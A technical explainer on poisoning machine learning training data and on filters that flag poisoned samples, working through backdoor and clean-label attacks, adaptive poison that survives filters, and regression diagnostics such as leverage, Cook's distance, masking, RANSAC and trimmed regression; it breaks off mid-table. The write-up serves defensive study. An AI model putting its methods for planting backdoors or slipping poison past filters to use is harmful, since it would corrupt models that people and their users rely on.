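# Filtering training data and using regression analysis to detect poisoned samples

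## Poisoned training data and what a filter is asked to do

Data poisoning corrupts a machine learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters training samples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, and can poison it by sending email to a spam filter that keeps learning or by editing a web page that someone will later scrape. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. It also lists attacks outside the laboratory. In one, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to try to corrupt its spam classifier. In another, attackers submitted near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that pools malware samples, which caused that family to be misclassified.

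A filter defends against poisoning by scoring training samples for suspicion, then removing the suspicious ones or giving them less weight. Some of these methods began as ordinary data cleaning, but the errors in a poisoned set are chosen by an attacker, who may know about the filter. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) reports that statistical methods that cope well with noise do badly against deliberate poisoning.

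### How a sample moves a model

Training is a search for the parameters that make a loss as small as possible, where the loss measures how badly the model fits its samples. In linear regression, which predicts a number from a list of features, Jagielski and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(D,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i,\theta)-y_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

Here $x_i$ holds the features of sample $i$, $y_i$ is its observed value, and $f(x_i,\theta)$ is the model's prediction under parameters $\theta$, which consist of the feature weights $w$ and a constant. The last term penalizes large weights. A neural network that classifies images uses a different measure of misfit but still sums it over the samples. Every sample therefore has some influence on the result.

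The simplest case, a model with no features that predicts one number for everybody, shows how far poisoned samples can shift a prediction. Without the penalty, the number that minimises the squared loss is the average of the observed values. Suppose the clean samples average 10 and the attacker wants the model to predict 11. An attacker who controls a tenth of the training set needs poisoned samples that average 20, and one who controls a hundredth needs samples that average 110. In general, the shift equals the poison rate times the difference between the poisoned and clean averages.

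The poison rate, ε, is the share of all training samples that are poisoned. Some papers instead use the ratio of poisoned to clean samples, α = p/n, where $p$ is the number of poisoned samples and $n$ the number of clean ones, so that ε = α/(1+α). The two are nearly equal when few samples are poisoned. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work seldom used a poison rate above 20%, reasoning that an attacker who poisons crowdsourced data or network traffic controls only a small fraction of it.

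### What the attacker is after

An availability attack raises the model's error on inputs in general. NIST gives the example of a spam filter. The attacker sends spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks ordinary messages until it becomes unusable. In regression, the attack makes the model predict wrong numbers. When Jagielski and colleagues poisoned a model that predicts doses of Warfarin, a blood thinner, the dose for three quarters of the patients changed by 93.49% on average.

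A targeted attack changes a model's output only on particular inputs. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers on poisoning, illustrates this with road signs. After the attack, the classifier mistakes one particular stop sign for a speed limit but classifies almost all the others correctly. A backdoor lets the attacker cause this error on demand. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to some training images and labels them "speed limit". The trained classifier then classifies any stop sign with the patch as a speed limit, but still recognises stop signs without it.

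Any of these attacks can use clean-label poison, in which the attacker changes only the content of a sample and the label still looks correct to a human. One attack in the survey adds a wave pattern, too faint to see, to training images and keeps their true labels. Clean-label attacks matter because many attackers can't control the labels. NIST points out that someone who uploads a malicious file to a threat-sharing platform controls the file, but antivirus software supplies the label.

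NIST notes that routine monitoring of accuracy usually reveals availability attacks. A targeted attack or a backdoor can leave accuracy on ordinary test data unchanged, in which case the usual check before release gives no warning. Filters matter most against these two kinds of attack, which are also the hardest for them to catch.

All these goals fit one formula. In the notation of Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker solves

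$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D',\theta^{\star})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{\star}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}(D_{\mathrm{tr}}\cup D_p,\,\theta)$$

The right-hand part is the defender's ordinary training run, which finds the parameters θ* that minimise the loss on the clean data $D_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and the poison $D_p$ together. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the poison to maximise $W$, which measures the attack's success against the resulting model on a set of untainted data $D'$. For an availability attack, $W$ is the error over all of $D'$. For a targeted attack, it covers only the chosen inputs, and for a backdoor, it covers only the inputs that contain the trigger, usually with a further term to preserve performance on everything else.

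Exact solutions take a lot of computation because one optimisation is nested inside the other. Each change to the poison changes the trained model, and Cinà and colleagues explain that the standard gradient method for tracking this takes time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Attackers therefore use approximations against large networks, so a filter that stops today's poison may not have been tested against the worst poison. When a defender installs a filter, θ* in the formula comes from whatever data the filter lets through. An attacker who knows the filter can include it in the inner problem and choose poison that survives it, which is called an adaptive attack.

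In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) give the attacker up to half the training data and full knowledge of the architecture, the training algorithm and the possible defences, but no control over the training run. This is a sensible setting for judging a filter, since a defence that works only while it stays secret is weak.

### Where a filter can act

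There are four points at which a defender can look for poison, and they differ mostly in what the defender must already have.

| When | What the filter examines | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, on raw data | Distances between samples, clusters, labels that disagree with those of similar samples | The data; sometimes a trusted set |
| After a first training run | The losses, predictions or inner representations of a model that has learned from the suspect data | The first trained model, and a second training run on what remains; often an assumed poison rate or a trusted set |
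| During training | Each sample's loss or gradient as the model changes | Control of the training procedure; often an assumed poison rate |
| After a failure | Which training samples drove one bad output | The trained model, the stored training data, and a failure that somebody noticed |

Surveys often use broader categories. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, divide defences into those used before, during and after training, and put the filter from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) in the "before" group. That filter cleans the data before the final training run, but it needs a trained network to do so, which adds computing time. On one graphics card, with the standard CIFAR-10 set of 50,000 small training images, Qi and colleagues needed 77 minutes to run this filter and 150 to run their own, and neither time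 includes training the final model.

In the procedure in the table's second row, the defender trains a throwaway model on the suspect data with no protection, lets the attack succeed, and then searches the compromised model for traces that lead back to the poisoned samples. Qi and colleagues found this pattern behind most earlier backdoor filters. They object that the defender can't control whether the traces appear. The traces can be faint when the poison rate is low, and an adaptive attacker can suppress them.

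A trusted set is a small collection of samples the defender knows to be clean. Qi and colleagues ask for 250 to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and suggest that a defender could take and label the photographs. That seems reasonable for road signs, but it is less clear who could vouch for a sample of the open web.

The need to assume a poison rate is easier to overlook, because researchers know the true rate in their own experiments. When Qi and colleagues ran the spectral-signatures filter for comparison, they set it to remove 1.5 times the true number of poisoned samples. A real defender has to guess that number, and will leave poison in the data if the guess is too low or remove clean samples if it is too high.

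Tracing a failure back to poisoned training data, which NIST calls poison forensics, involves less guessing than filtering beforehand because the defender starts from a known bad output, but it doesn't protect anyone that failure has already harmed.

### The assumption underneath

Every filter relies on the idea that samples must differ measurably from the rest to change the model. Cinà and colleagues argue that poison that looked exactly like the other training data would have no effect on training. The example of the average supports this, because an attacker with fewer samples must place them further from the rest, which makes them easier to see.

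This argument is weaker for neural networks. A network with millions of parameters can learn a response to one odd pattern and leave its other outputs nearly unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need extreme values. Having fewer poisoned samples also makes them harder to detect in a network, whereas it makes them stand out more when the target is an average. NIST reports that data cleaning works best when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data.

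A deeper difficulty is that clean data also contains many unusual samples. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing the labels. A hat then pushed the trained model towards "cat" whatever the picture showed. Yet the altered pictures were still correctly labelled cats, so it is unclear whether a filter should flag them. They also found a working trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could induce the answer "tennis ball", because of what the ordinary training images for that class look like. They conclude that without some assumption about the data or the attack, backdoor triggers can't be distinguished from natural features, so the task of telling them apart has no definite answer.

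Each family of filters relies on a different assumption and fails where that assumption is false. Some rely on poisoned and clean samples forming separate groups in the network's representations, but attackers have since built poison that blends in with clean samples. Others rely on the trigger being small or having a certain shape, which is not true of a trigger such as a hat. Some rely on poison never helping the model on clean inputs, though some clean-label poison does help. Another group of defences relies on every feature the model needs appearing in more samples than the attacker can poison. Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that this holds for real data, where many useful features occur in only a handful of samples.

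They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which a single extra training sample changes the model's output most. If some natural feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better backdoor than the planted one, and there would be no reason to catch the planted one instead. The assumption also implies that the filter will flag a harmless feature in a clean dataset, since some feature is always the strongest.

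Theoretical work doesn't suggest an easy way to filter out backdoors. Manoj and Blum (2021) prove in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that, under certain assumptions, filtering them out is nearly equivalent to robust generalisation, which means learning a model that stays accurate when an adversary tampers with its inputs. Researchers have put a great deal of effort into robust generalisation, but NIST still considers it an open problem.

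### How to judge a filter

A filter scores each sample and uses a rule to decide from the score whether to flag it. A looser rule flags more poisoned samples but also more clean ones, so evaluating a filter requires two numbers. The detection rate is the share of poisoned samples flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean samples flagged. Qi and colleagues describe the usual aim as getting the highest detection rate within a fixed limit on false alarms.

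When poisoned samples are rare, even a filter with a low false alarm rate can flag far more clean samples than poisoned ones. If a training set of 1,000,000 samples contains 1,000 poisoned ones, a filter with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5% catches 950 of them. It also discards 5% of the 999,000 clean samples, which is 49,950. Under 2% of the 50,900 flagged samples are poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A person reviewing the flagged samples by hand would go through about fifty clean samples for each poisoned one, and nobody could treat a flag as evidence against whoever supplied the sample.

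The trade-off is better if the defender simply discards the flagged samples. Losing 5% of the data to cut the number of poisoned samples twenty-fold may be worthwhile when data is plentiful. How worthwhile depends on which clean samples are lost, and filters that look for unusual samples will tend to remove rare but genuine cases first. Defenders who haven't been attacked also lose data and accuracy. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the spectral-signatures filter discarded 15% of the samples in an unpoisoned version of CIFAR-10, and accuracy after retraining fell from 94.1% to 91.3%. The filter discarded 39.1% of the samples in an unpoisoned dataset of German traffic signs.

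The filter missed 50 poisoned samples, and the only way to tell whether they matter is to retrain on the filtered data and measure the attack success rate, which for a backdoor is how often the model assigns the attacker's label to an input with the trigger. Fifty may be enough for the attack to work. Khaddaj and colleagues cite work in which about 100 poisoned samples sufficed against web-scale datasets, and in language models the number an attacker needs seems to stay nearly constant as the training set grows.

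Qi and colleagues ran this test on the traffic signs, against an attack that blends a faint image into 1% of the training samples. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time. Activation clustering, a filter that groups samples by their representations, caught 95.6% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 8.9% of the clean ones. It missed about 17 of the roughly 390 poisoned images in a training set of 39,211, and the attack still succeeded 71.8% of the time after retraining. Another filter, SCAn, caught almost the same share, 95.5%, and the attack succeeded 37.0% of the time after retraining, though that figure varied considerably between runs.

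On CIFAR-10, with the same kind of attack at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the spectral-signatures filter caught less of the poison, 91.8%, but attack success dropped from 93.5% to 7.3%. About a dozen poisoned images remained, evidently too few for that attack to work on that dataset. A defender could not have predicted from the detection rates which of these outcomes to expect.

A published detection rate therefore applies only to the filter, attack and dataset that were tested. Cinà and colleagues counted around fifty defences tested on backdoors triggered by a simple patch, but eleven tested on triggers that look like a natural part of the scene, such as sunglasses on a face. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) presents a filter that can find every backdoor sample while flagging 20% of the clean ones, which would mean discarding nearly 200,000 clean samples in the million-sample example. The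 paper also reports that, for a few attacks, a model retrained on the data that passed the filter still had a high attack success rate. It presents the filter as a way to identify poison and does not recommend retraining on the remaining data.

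## How residuals, leverage and influence flag points in a regression

Linear regression is the simplest setting for a filter because each sample's effect on the fitted model has an exact formula. Statisticians published several of these formulas in the 1970s to help analysts find unusual cases in small datasets. Some of the resulting tests fail when an attacker places several bad samples together.

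A small example shows what each formula measures. The five clean points (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) and (5,5) lie exactly on the line y = x. An attacker adds a sixth point at (10,0), where that line predicts y = 10.

### Least squares and the hat matrix

Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the observed value minus the value the line predicts. Put the features in a matrix $X$ with one row per sample and a column of ones for the constant, and put the observed values in a vector $y$. The fitted coefficients are $\hat\beta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, and the fitted values are

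$$\hat y = X\hat\beta = Hy,\qquad H=X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

$H$ is called the hat matrix because it turns $y$ into the fitted values $\hat{y}$, read "y-hat". Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit the name to the statistician John Tukey. The entry $h_{ij}$ is the weight of sample $j$'s observed value in sample $i$'s fitted value. These weights depend only on the features, so they stay the same whatever values of $y$ the attacker supplies.

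For the six points, the fitted line has a slope of about −0.15 and a constant of 3.11. One poisoned point has turned a rising line into a slightly falling one. The formula for the slope of a straight line shows how:

$$\text{slope}=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

Carnegie Mellon University's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) explains that a sample whose $x$ equals the average has no effect on the slope, and that the effect grows as $x$ moves away from the average. Here the average is 4.17. The five clean points together add 7.08 to the numerator of the slope, while the poisoned point, whose $x$ is far above the average, subtracts 14.58.

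### What each score measures

The table gives five scores for each point, all from the fit to all six.

| Point | Residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out residual | Studentized residual | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | −1.97 | 0.36 | −3.09 | −1.22 | 0.42 |
| (2,2) | −0.82 | 0.26 | −1.11 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| (3,3) | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| (4,4) | 1.48 | 0.17 | 1.77 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
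| (5,5) | 2.62 | 0.18 | 3.20 | 1.43 | 0.23 |
| (10,0), poisoned | −1.64 | 0.84 | −10.00 | −2.00 | 10.20 |

The obvious score, the **residual** $e_i=y_i-\hat y_i$, flags a clean point here, because two clean points have larger residuals than the poisoned one. A filter that repeatedly deleted the point with the largest residual and refitted the line would remove (5,5), (4,4), (3,3) and (2,2), in that order, and still keep the poisoned point.

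**Leverage** is the diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ of the hat matrix, usually shortened to $h_i$. It is the weight of a sample's own observed value in its own fitted value. For a straight line it equals

$$h_i=\frac1n+\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)^2}$$

Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all samples add up to $p$, the number of coefficients, so the average is $p/n$. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest looking closely at any sample above $2p/n$. Penn State's *Influential Points*, a chapter of online course notes, gives $3p/n$ as a common alternative, which the statistics package Minitab uses. With six points and two coefficients, these cut-offs are 0.67 and 1. The poisoned point has a leverage of 0.84, so the first cut-off flags it. The second can't flag any sample, because leverage never exceeds 1.

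Leverage is most useful when there are too many features to plot. Hoaglin and Welsch analyze data on ten wood beams, with specific gravity and moisture content as the features and strength as the observed value. Beam 4 is unremarkable on either feature alone, but the combination is unusual, and its leverage of 0.604 is just above the cut-off of 0.6.

Clean samples can also have high leverage. A clean point at (10,10) would have the same leverage as the poisoned one, and it would make the slope estimate more precise. A filter that removed every high-leverage sample would discard some of the most informative data.

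**The leave-one-out residual** measures how far a sample lies from a line fitted without it. There is no need to refit. Let $\hat y_{(i)}$ be the prediction for sample $i$ from the model fitted to all the others. If the observed value had been exactly $\hat y_{(i)}$, adding the sample would have left the fit alone. Any difference from that value moves the fitted value by a fraction $h_i$ of the difference:

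$$\hat y_i=\hat y_{(i)}+h_i\,(y_i-\hat y_{(i)})\quad\Rightarrow\quad y_i-\hat y_{(i)}=\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}$$

So a point's ordinary residual is only $1-h_i$ times its distance from the line fitted without it. The poisoned point lies 10 below the line through the clean points, but its leverage of 0.84 pulls the fitted line down until the point is only 1.64 below it. The point at (5,5) has little leverage, so leaving it out of the fit increases its residual only from 2.62 to 3.20.

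**The studentized residual** puts residuals on a common scale. Residuals at high-leverage points vary less, because the line follows those points closely, so the formula divides each one by an estimate of its own standard deviation:

$$r_i=\frac{e_i}{s\sqrt{1-h_i}},\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_k e_k^2$$

Penn State reports that Minitab flags values beyond 2 in either direction, and that analysts generally treat a value beyond 3 as an outlier. The poisoned point has the largest value in the table but doesn't pass either limit. A bad sample also inflates $s$, so this version of the residual can't exceed $\sqrt{n-p}$, which is 2 here, and no point could pass either limit.

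The usual fix is to estimate $s$ without the sample in question, which gives the externally studentized residual. For the poisoned point, this residual is infinite because the other five points lie exactly on a line. In a four-point example from Penn State, the clean points don't lie exactly on a line, and the bad point has a residual of only −0.42 but an externally studentized residual of −19.8.

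If the noise is normally distributed, the external version follows Student's t distribution with $n-p-1$ degrees of freedom, so a defender can choose a false alarm rate for clean data. That rate applies to each sample separately. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a 5% test applied to every point will flag about 5% of a clean dataset, and the university suggests dividing the significance level by the number of samples. This makes false alarms rare, but the test then misses moderate outliers.

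**Cook's distance** measures influence, meaning how much the whole fit changes when one sample goes. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, defines it as the squared shift in the coefficients, scaled by the precision of the fit, and shows that it splits into two familiar parts:

$$D_i=\frac{(\hat\beta_{(i)}-\hat\beta)^\top X^\top X\,(\hat\beta_{(i)}-\hat\beta)}{p\,s^2}=\frac{r_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}$$

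Here $\hat\beta_{(i)}$ holds the coefficients fitted without sample $i$. The first part of the product measures how badly the sample fits, and the second measures how much leverage it has. Cook gives four hypothetical samples with identical influence. They range from one with an unremarkable studentized residual of 1 and a leverage of 0.9 to one with a residual of 5.2 and a leverage of 0.25.

A point can have the greatest Cook's distance in a dataset without having the largest studentized residual or the largest leverage. In data relating US employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962, the year with the greatest Cook's distance was 1951. Cook notes that picking out the largest studentized residual and the largest leverage would have missed it.

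Cook judges whether $D_i$ is large by comparing it with the F distribution with $p$ and $n-p$ degrees of freedom. If $D_i$ equals the median of that distribution, removing the sample moves the coefficients to the edge of their 50% confidence region, which he calls a possible cause for concern. He would like the coefficients to stay well inside the 10% region whichever sample is removed. Penn State's simpler guideline is to investigate any sample with a value above 0.5 and to treat any above 1 as probably influential. The poisoned point has a value of 10.2, so removing it moves the coefficients to the edge of the 97% region. No clean point reaches 0.5.

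Two of the five scores, the leave-one-out residual and Cook's distance, single out the poisoned point by a wide margin. Hoaglin and Welsch caution against discarding data automatically because of such scores, which they treat as clues to follow up. An analyst with ten beams can follow up by measuring beam 4 again, but a filter that runs over a million samples has to rely on the score alone.

### Masking and swamping

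Attackers usually insert more than one poisoned sample. Adding a second poisoned point at (10,0), so that two of the seven points are poisoned, lowers the slope to −0.25 and changes the scores substantially.

| Score | (1,1) | (5,5) | Each poisoned point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | −2.14 | 2.86 | −0.89 |
| Leverage | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Leave-one-out residual | −3.26 | 3.33 | −1.64 |
| Externally studentized residual | −1.60 | 2.14 | −0.60 |
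| Cook's distance | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Both poisoned points now pass every test. Their leverage is below the $2p/n$ cut-off, now 0.57, and their Cook's distance is lower than that of (5,5). This is called masking, in which poisoned samples pull the fit so far towards themselves that they no longer look unusual. The reverse problem is swamping, in which the distorted fit makes clean samples look suspicious. The point at (5,5) has an externally studentized residual above 2, and (1,1) has a Cook's distance above 0.5. A filter using those cut-offs would remove these two clean points and keep both poisoned ones.

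Single-deletion scores fail here because they measure the effect of removing one sample while keeping all the others. If one poisoned point is removed, the other still keeps the fitted line down. The remaining points give the original six-point fit, so the leave-one-out residual is −1.64, the same as the ordinary residual in the first table.

The two points also share leverage, so it is less likely to flag either one. Lecture notes from Dalhousie University prove that $r$ samples with identical features each have a leverage of at most $1/r$. In a dataset of 100 samples with five coefficients, the $2p/n$ cut-off is 0.1, so none of ten samples with identical features could exceed it.

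The same thing happens in real data with no attacker. Penn State fits infection risk against average length of stay for 112 US hospitals. Two hospitals with very long stays tilt the line, but their externally studentized residuals are only −1.53 and −1.46, because deleting either one leaves the other to tilt it. Minitab marks five other hospitals for large residuals, about as many as one would expect by chance. The leverage rule did flag the pair, which is a good reason to check leverage separately. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) shows both effects in a simulation with 20 outliers among 200 cases. The ordinary fit hid outliers and flagged many clean cases, while the paper's proposed robust fit did neither.

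The natural remedy for masking is to delete samples in groups. Deleting both poisoned points brings the discrepancy back to −10, and the hat matrix again provides this value without refitting. For two identical samples, the denominator $1-h_{ii}$ becomes $1-h_{ii}-h_{ij}$, where $h_{ij}$ is the hat matrix entry linking them. The 2024 paper *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* reviews the history of masking and cites earlier work showing that how much two points mask each other depends on their residuals, their leverages and $h_{ij}$.

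It is hard to know which group to delete. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten samples from a thousand, too many to check. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2016) proposes a group-deletion procedure that avoids an exhaustive search. It combines two statistics, one effective against masking and the other against swamping.

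Another approach measures each sample against a core of the data that is probably clean. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) finds such a core by looking for a compact cluster in the features, then recomputes leverage relative to it. If the core were the five clean points, each poisoned point would have a leverage of 5.1 instead of 0.46. (Leverage can exceed 1 here because the point is no longer part of the fit.) But a clean point at (10,10) would also have a leverage of 5.1, and according to the paper, the method may delete some good high-leverage samples.

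### Huber's loss

A defender can change the loss so that bad samples have less effect on the fit, and then look at the residuals from that fit. Statisticians call this robust regression. Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1992, first published in 1964) deals with the simplest case, estimating a single central value from contaminated data. Huber's estimators fall between the mean, which one extreme value can shift by any amount, and the median, which such a value barely changes.

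Carried over to regression, the idea gives a loss that is squared for small residuals and grows in a straight line for large ones:

$$\rho(e)=\begin{cases}e^2 & |e|\le c\\ 2c|e|-c^2 & |e|>c\end{cases}$$

The threshold $c$ usually comes from a robust estimate of how noisy the data is. Once a residual exceeds $c$, making it larger doesn't increase its effect on the fit. In the earlier example of a model that predicts one number for everybody, this would stop an attacker from compensating for a low poison rate with more extreme values.

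Huber's loss gives only partial protection when the regression has features. A sample's pull on the slope is its capped residual multiplied by $x_i$, and the loss does not limit $x_i$. A high-leverage sample can also pull the line so close to itself that its residual is too small for the cap to apply.

Both happen with the six points. With $c=1$, the fitted slope is −0.24, which is worse than the −0.15 from least squares. The poisoned point's residual is only −0.82, so it keeps its full weight, while the loss reduces the weight of three clean points, including (5,5), whose weight falls to a third. Using the absolute residual for residuals of every size is worse still. The fitted line then passes through the poisoned point with a slope of −0.43, because its absolute residuals add up to 8.6, whereas the correct line has an absolute residual of 10 at the poisoned point alone.

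Huber's loss keeps growing with the residual, but even a loss that stops growing can leave the defender with the attacker's line if the search begins from a fit that the poison has already bent. Suppose each sample's loss is its squared residual, capped at 4.84, the value for a residual of 2.2. The correct line now clearly has the lowest total loss, 4.84. But a method that starts from the least-squares line and improves it step by step may never reach the correct line. At the start, only (5,5) is over the limit, so the method sets that point aside and refits, giving a slope of −0.20. Again only (5,5) is over the limit, so the search stops at a total loss of 12.84.

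### RANSAC

Fischler and Bolles (1981), in *Random Sample Consensus*, avoid that starting point. They developed their method, RANSAC, for image analysis, where the software that detects features in a picture makes gross errors. Rather than fitting all the data and discarding what fits badly, RANSAC fits very small random subsets and looks for one that many other samples agree with. *RANSAC Paradigm*, from the course notes for MPHY0026, sets out the steps:

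1. Draw at random the smallest number of samples that determines a model, which is two for a straight line.
2. Fit the model to those samples.
3. Count the samples that lie within a chosen tolerance of it. These form the consensus set.
4. If the set is large enough, refit the model to the whole set. Otherwise draw again.

The six points form 15 pairs. Ten contain only clean points, and each of those gives the line y = x, which fits all five clean points. The other five pairs include the poisoned point, and with a tolerance of 0.5 none of their lines fits a third point. Adding a second poisoned point at (10,0) doesn't change the outcome, because a line through the poison and one clean point then fits three points, while y = x fits five. Leverage gives a poisoned sample no advantage here, because the sample can affect only the fits for which RANSAC draws it.

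The number of draws depends on the share of clean data. If $g$ is that share and each draw takes $N$ samples, the probability that $L$ draws all include at least one bad sample is roughly

$$(1-g^N)^L$$

Fisher (2002), in *The RANSAC (Random Sample Consensus) Algorithm*, uses this relation to find $L$. At a poison rate of 20%, five draws bring the risk of failure below 1% for a straight line. A model with ten features and a constant needs 52 draws of 11 samples each, and one with 100 features needs about 28 billion draws. RANSAC therefore suits problems with few coefficients. Even then, the defender has to guess the poison rate to choose the number of draws and the size of the consensus to require.

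The tolerance also admits poisoned points that lie close to the clean line. A point at (10, 9.6) would join the consensus set and lower the slope from 1 to 0.95. One such point does little harm, but an attacker with many samples can push them all in the same direction. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) points out that the residuals of good and bad samples can overlap even when the true coefficients are known, so a perfect fit doesn't settle which samples are bad. Jagielski and colleagues found that statistical methods including Huber's method and RANSAC do badly against deliberate poisoning.

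## Trimmed regression and the TRIM algorithm

Trimmed regression fits a model to the samples it fits best and ignores the rest. Huber's loss caps the influence of a badly fitting sample, whereas trimming removes that influence entirely. The idea is about as old as least squares. *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015) quotes Adrien-Marie Legendre, who in 1805 advised throwing out the equations whose errors look too large and solving for the unknowns with the others. Because masking can hide the bad equations, a trimmed method has to choose the samples and the fit together.

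### Least trimmed squares

Let $N$ be the number of samples in the whole training set, of which $n$ are clean and $p$ are poisoned. Peter Rousseeuw proposed least trimmed squares in 1984. The analyst picks a number $h$ between $N/2$ and $N$, and looks for the parameters that minimise the sum of the $h$ smallest squared residuals:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{h}\bigl(r^2(\theta)\bigr)_{(i)},\qquad \bigl(r^2(\theta)\bigr)_{(1)}\le\dots\le\bigl(r^2(\theta)\bigr)_{(N)}$$

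This amounts to finding the $h$ samples that a single line can fit most closely.

Statisticians rate such methods by their breakdown value, the smallest share of bad samples that can shift the estimate by an arbitrarily large amount. *Non-asymptotic analysis of the performance of the penalized least trimmed squares* (2025) gives 0% for both least squares and the absolute-residual version, and 50% for least trimmed squares. Reaching 50% requires an $h$ near $N/2$. For larger $h$, the breakdown value is about $(N-h)/N$. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, describe $h=0.75N$ as the usual choice, which tolerates 25% bad samples.

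A high breakdown value rules out unlimited damage, but a limited shift can still ruin a model. The guarantee also adds little against many attackers, because a simple range check would already reject arbitrarily large values.

Trimming can still find groups of bad samples that least squares hides. Hubert and colleagues describe a sky survey of 56,744 stars, where analysts predicted one measurement of each star's light from eight others. The least-squares residuals suggested that all but some isolated outliers followed one trend. Least trimmed squares revealed a large group with big residuals and unusual features, which had pulled the least-squares fit towards itself. These were giant stars, which behave differently from the others. Their data were correct, but a filter that deleted samples with large residuals would have removed them.

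Trimming also wastes good samples when the data is clean, since with $h=0.75N$ the fit ignores a quarter of them. Standard software therefore adds a reweighting step, which estimates the noise level from the trimmed fit, readmits every sample whose residual is within about 2.24 standard deviations, and fits again.

The harder problem is finding the best $h$ samples. Zuo (2022), in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator*, points out that there is no formula for this like the one for ordinary least squares. According to *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares*, the number of steps in an exact search grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so the search is feasible only for small datasets.

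In practice, software improves a rough fit with a concentration step, or C-step, which takes the $h$ samples with the smallest residuals and refits to those. The new fit never has a higher trimmed loss than the old one. Repeating the step always leads to a fit that no longer changes, but Hubert and colleagues warn that, in the closely related problem of estimating a covariance matrix, this fit may not be the best one. The remedy is to start from many random subsets and keep the result with the lowest loss. *RobPy* (2024), a paper on a Python package for robust statistics, describes its implementation this way. By default, the package draws 500 starting subsets, applies two C-steps to each and keeps the ten best models.

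### How TRIM works

TRIM applies this scheme to poisoned training data. Jagielski and colleagues set the number of samples to keep equal to the number of clean ones, $n$, and minimise over the parameters $\theta$ and the kept subset $I$ at once:

$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\;\mathcal{L}(D^{I},\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I\subset\{1,\dots,N\},\;|I|=n$$

Here $D^I$ is the part of the training set that $I$ selects, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the mean squared error plus the usual penalty on large weights. If the defender knew the clean samples, fitting the parameters would be easy. If the defender knew the right parameters, picking the samples with the smallest residuals would be easy. TRIM alternates between the two:

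1. Pick $n$ of the $N$ samples at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all $N$ samples under that model, and keep the $n$ samples with the smallest.
3. Refit the model to the samples kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

A sample dropped in one round can return in the next, because step 2 always selects from the whole training set. The penalty doesn't affect this selection, since it depends only on the weights and not on which samples TRIM keeps.

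TRIM always discards exactly $p$ samples, so even when $p$ equals the number of poisoned samples, it discards one clean sample for each poisoned sample it keeps.

Much of this existed before 2018. In *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets*, Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013) combined trimming with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and proved that a single outlier can make ordinary LASSO completely unreliable. Bhatia and colleagues had analysed nearly the same loop under the name TORRENT, with an attacker who sees the data before choosing which observed values to corrupt. Jagielski and colleagues describe their contribution as applying trimming to penalised regression under attack and showing that it works on real datasets.

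### TRIM on six points

The leverage example, with five clean points on the line y = x and a poisoned one at (10,0), shows how much TRIM's result depends on step 1. With $n=5$, TRIM leaves out one of the six points at a time, so it has six possible starting subsets.

| Left out at the start | Slope of the first fit | Left out at the end | Final line | Mean squared error on the five points kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
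| (10,0), poisoned | 1 | (10,0), poisoned | y = x | 0 |
| (1,1) | −0.34 | (1,1) | y = 4.43 − 0.34x | 2.06 |
| (2,2) | −0.19 | (5,5) | y = 2.8 − 0.2x | 1.60 |
| (3,3) | −0.14 | (5,5) | y = 2.8 − 0.2x | 1.60 |
| (4,4) | −0.14 | (5,5) | y = 2.8 − 0.2x | 1.60 |
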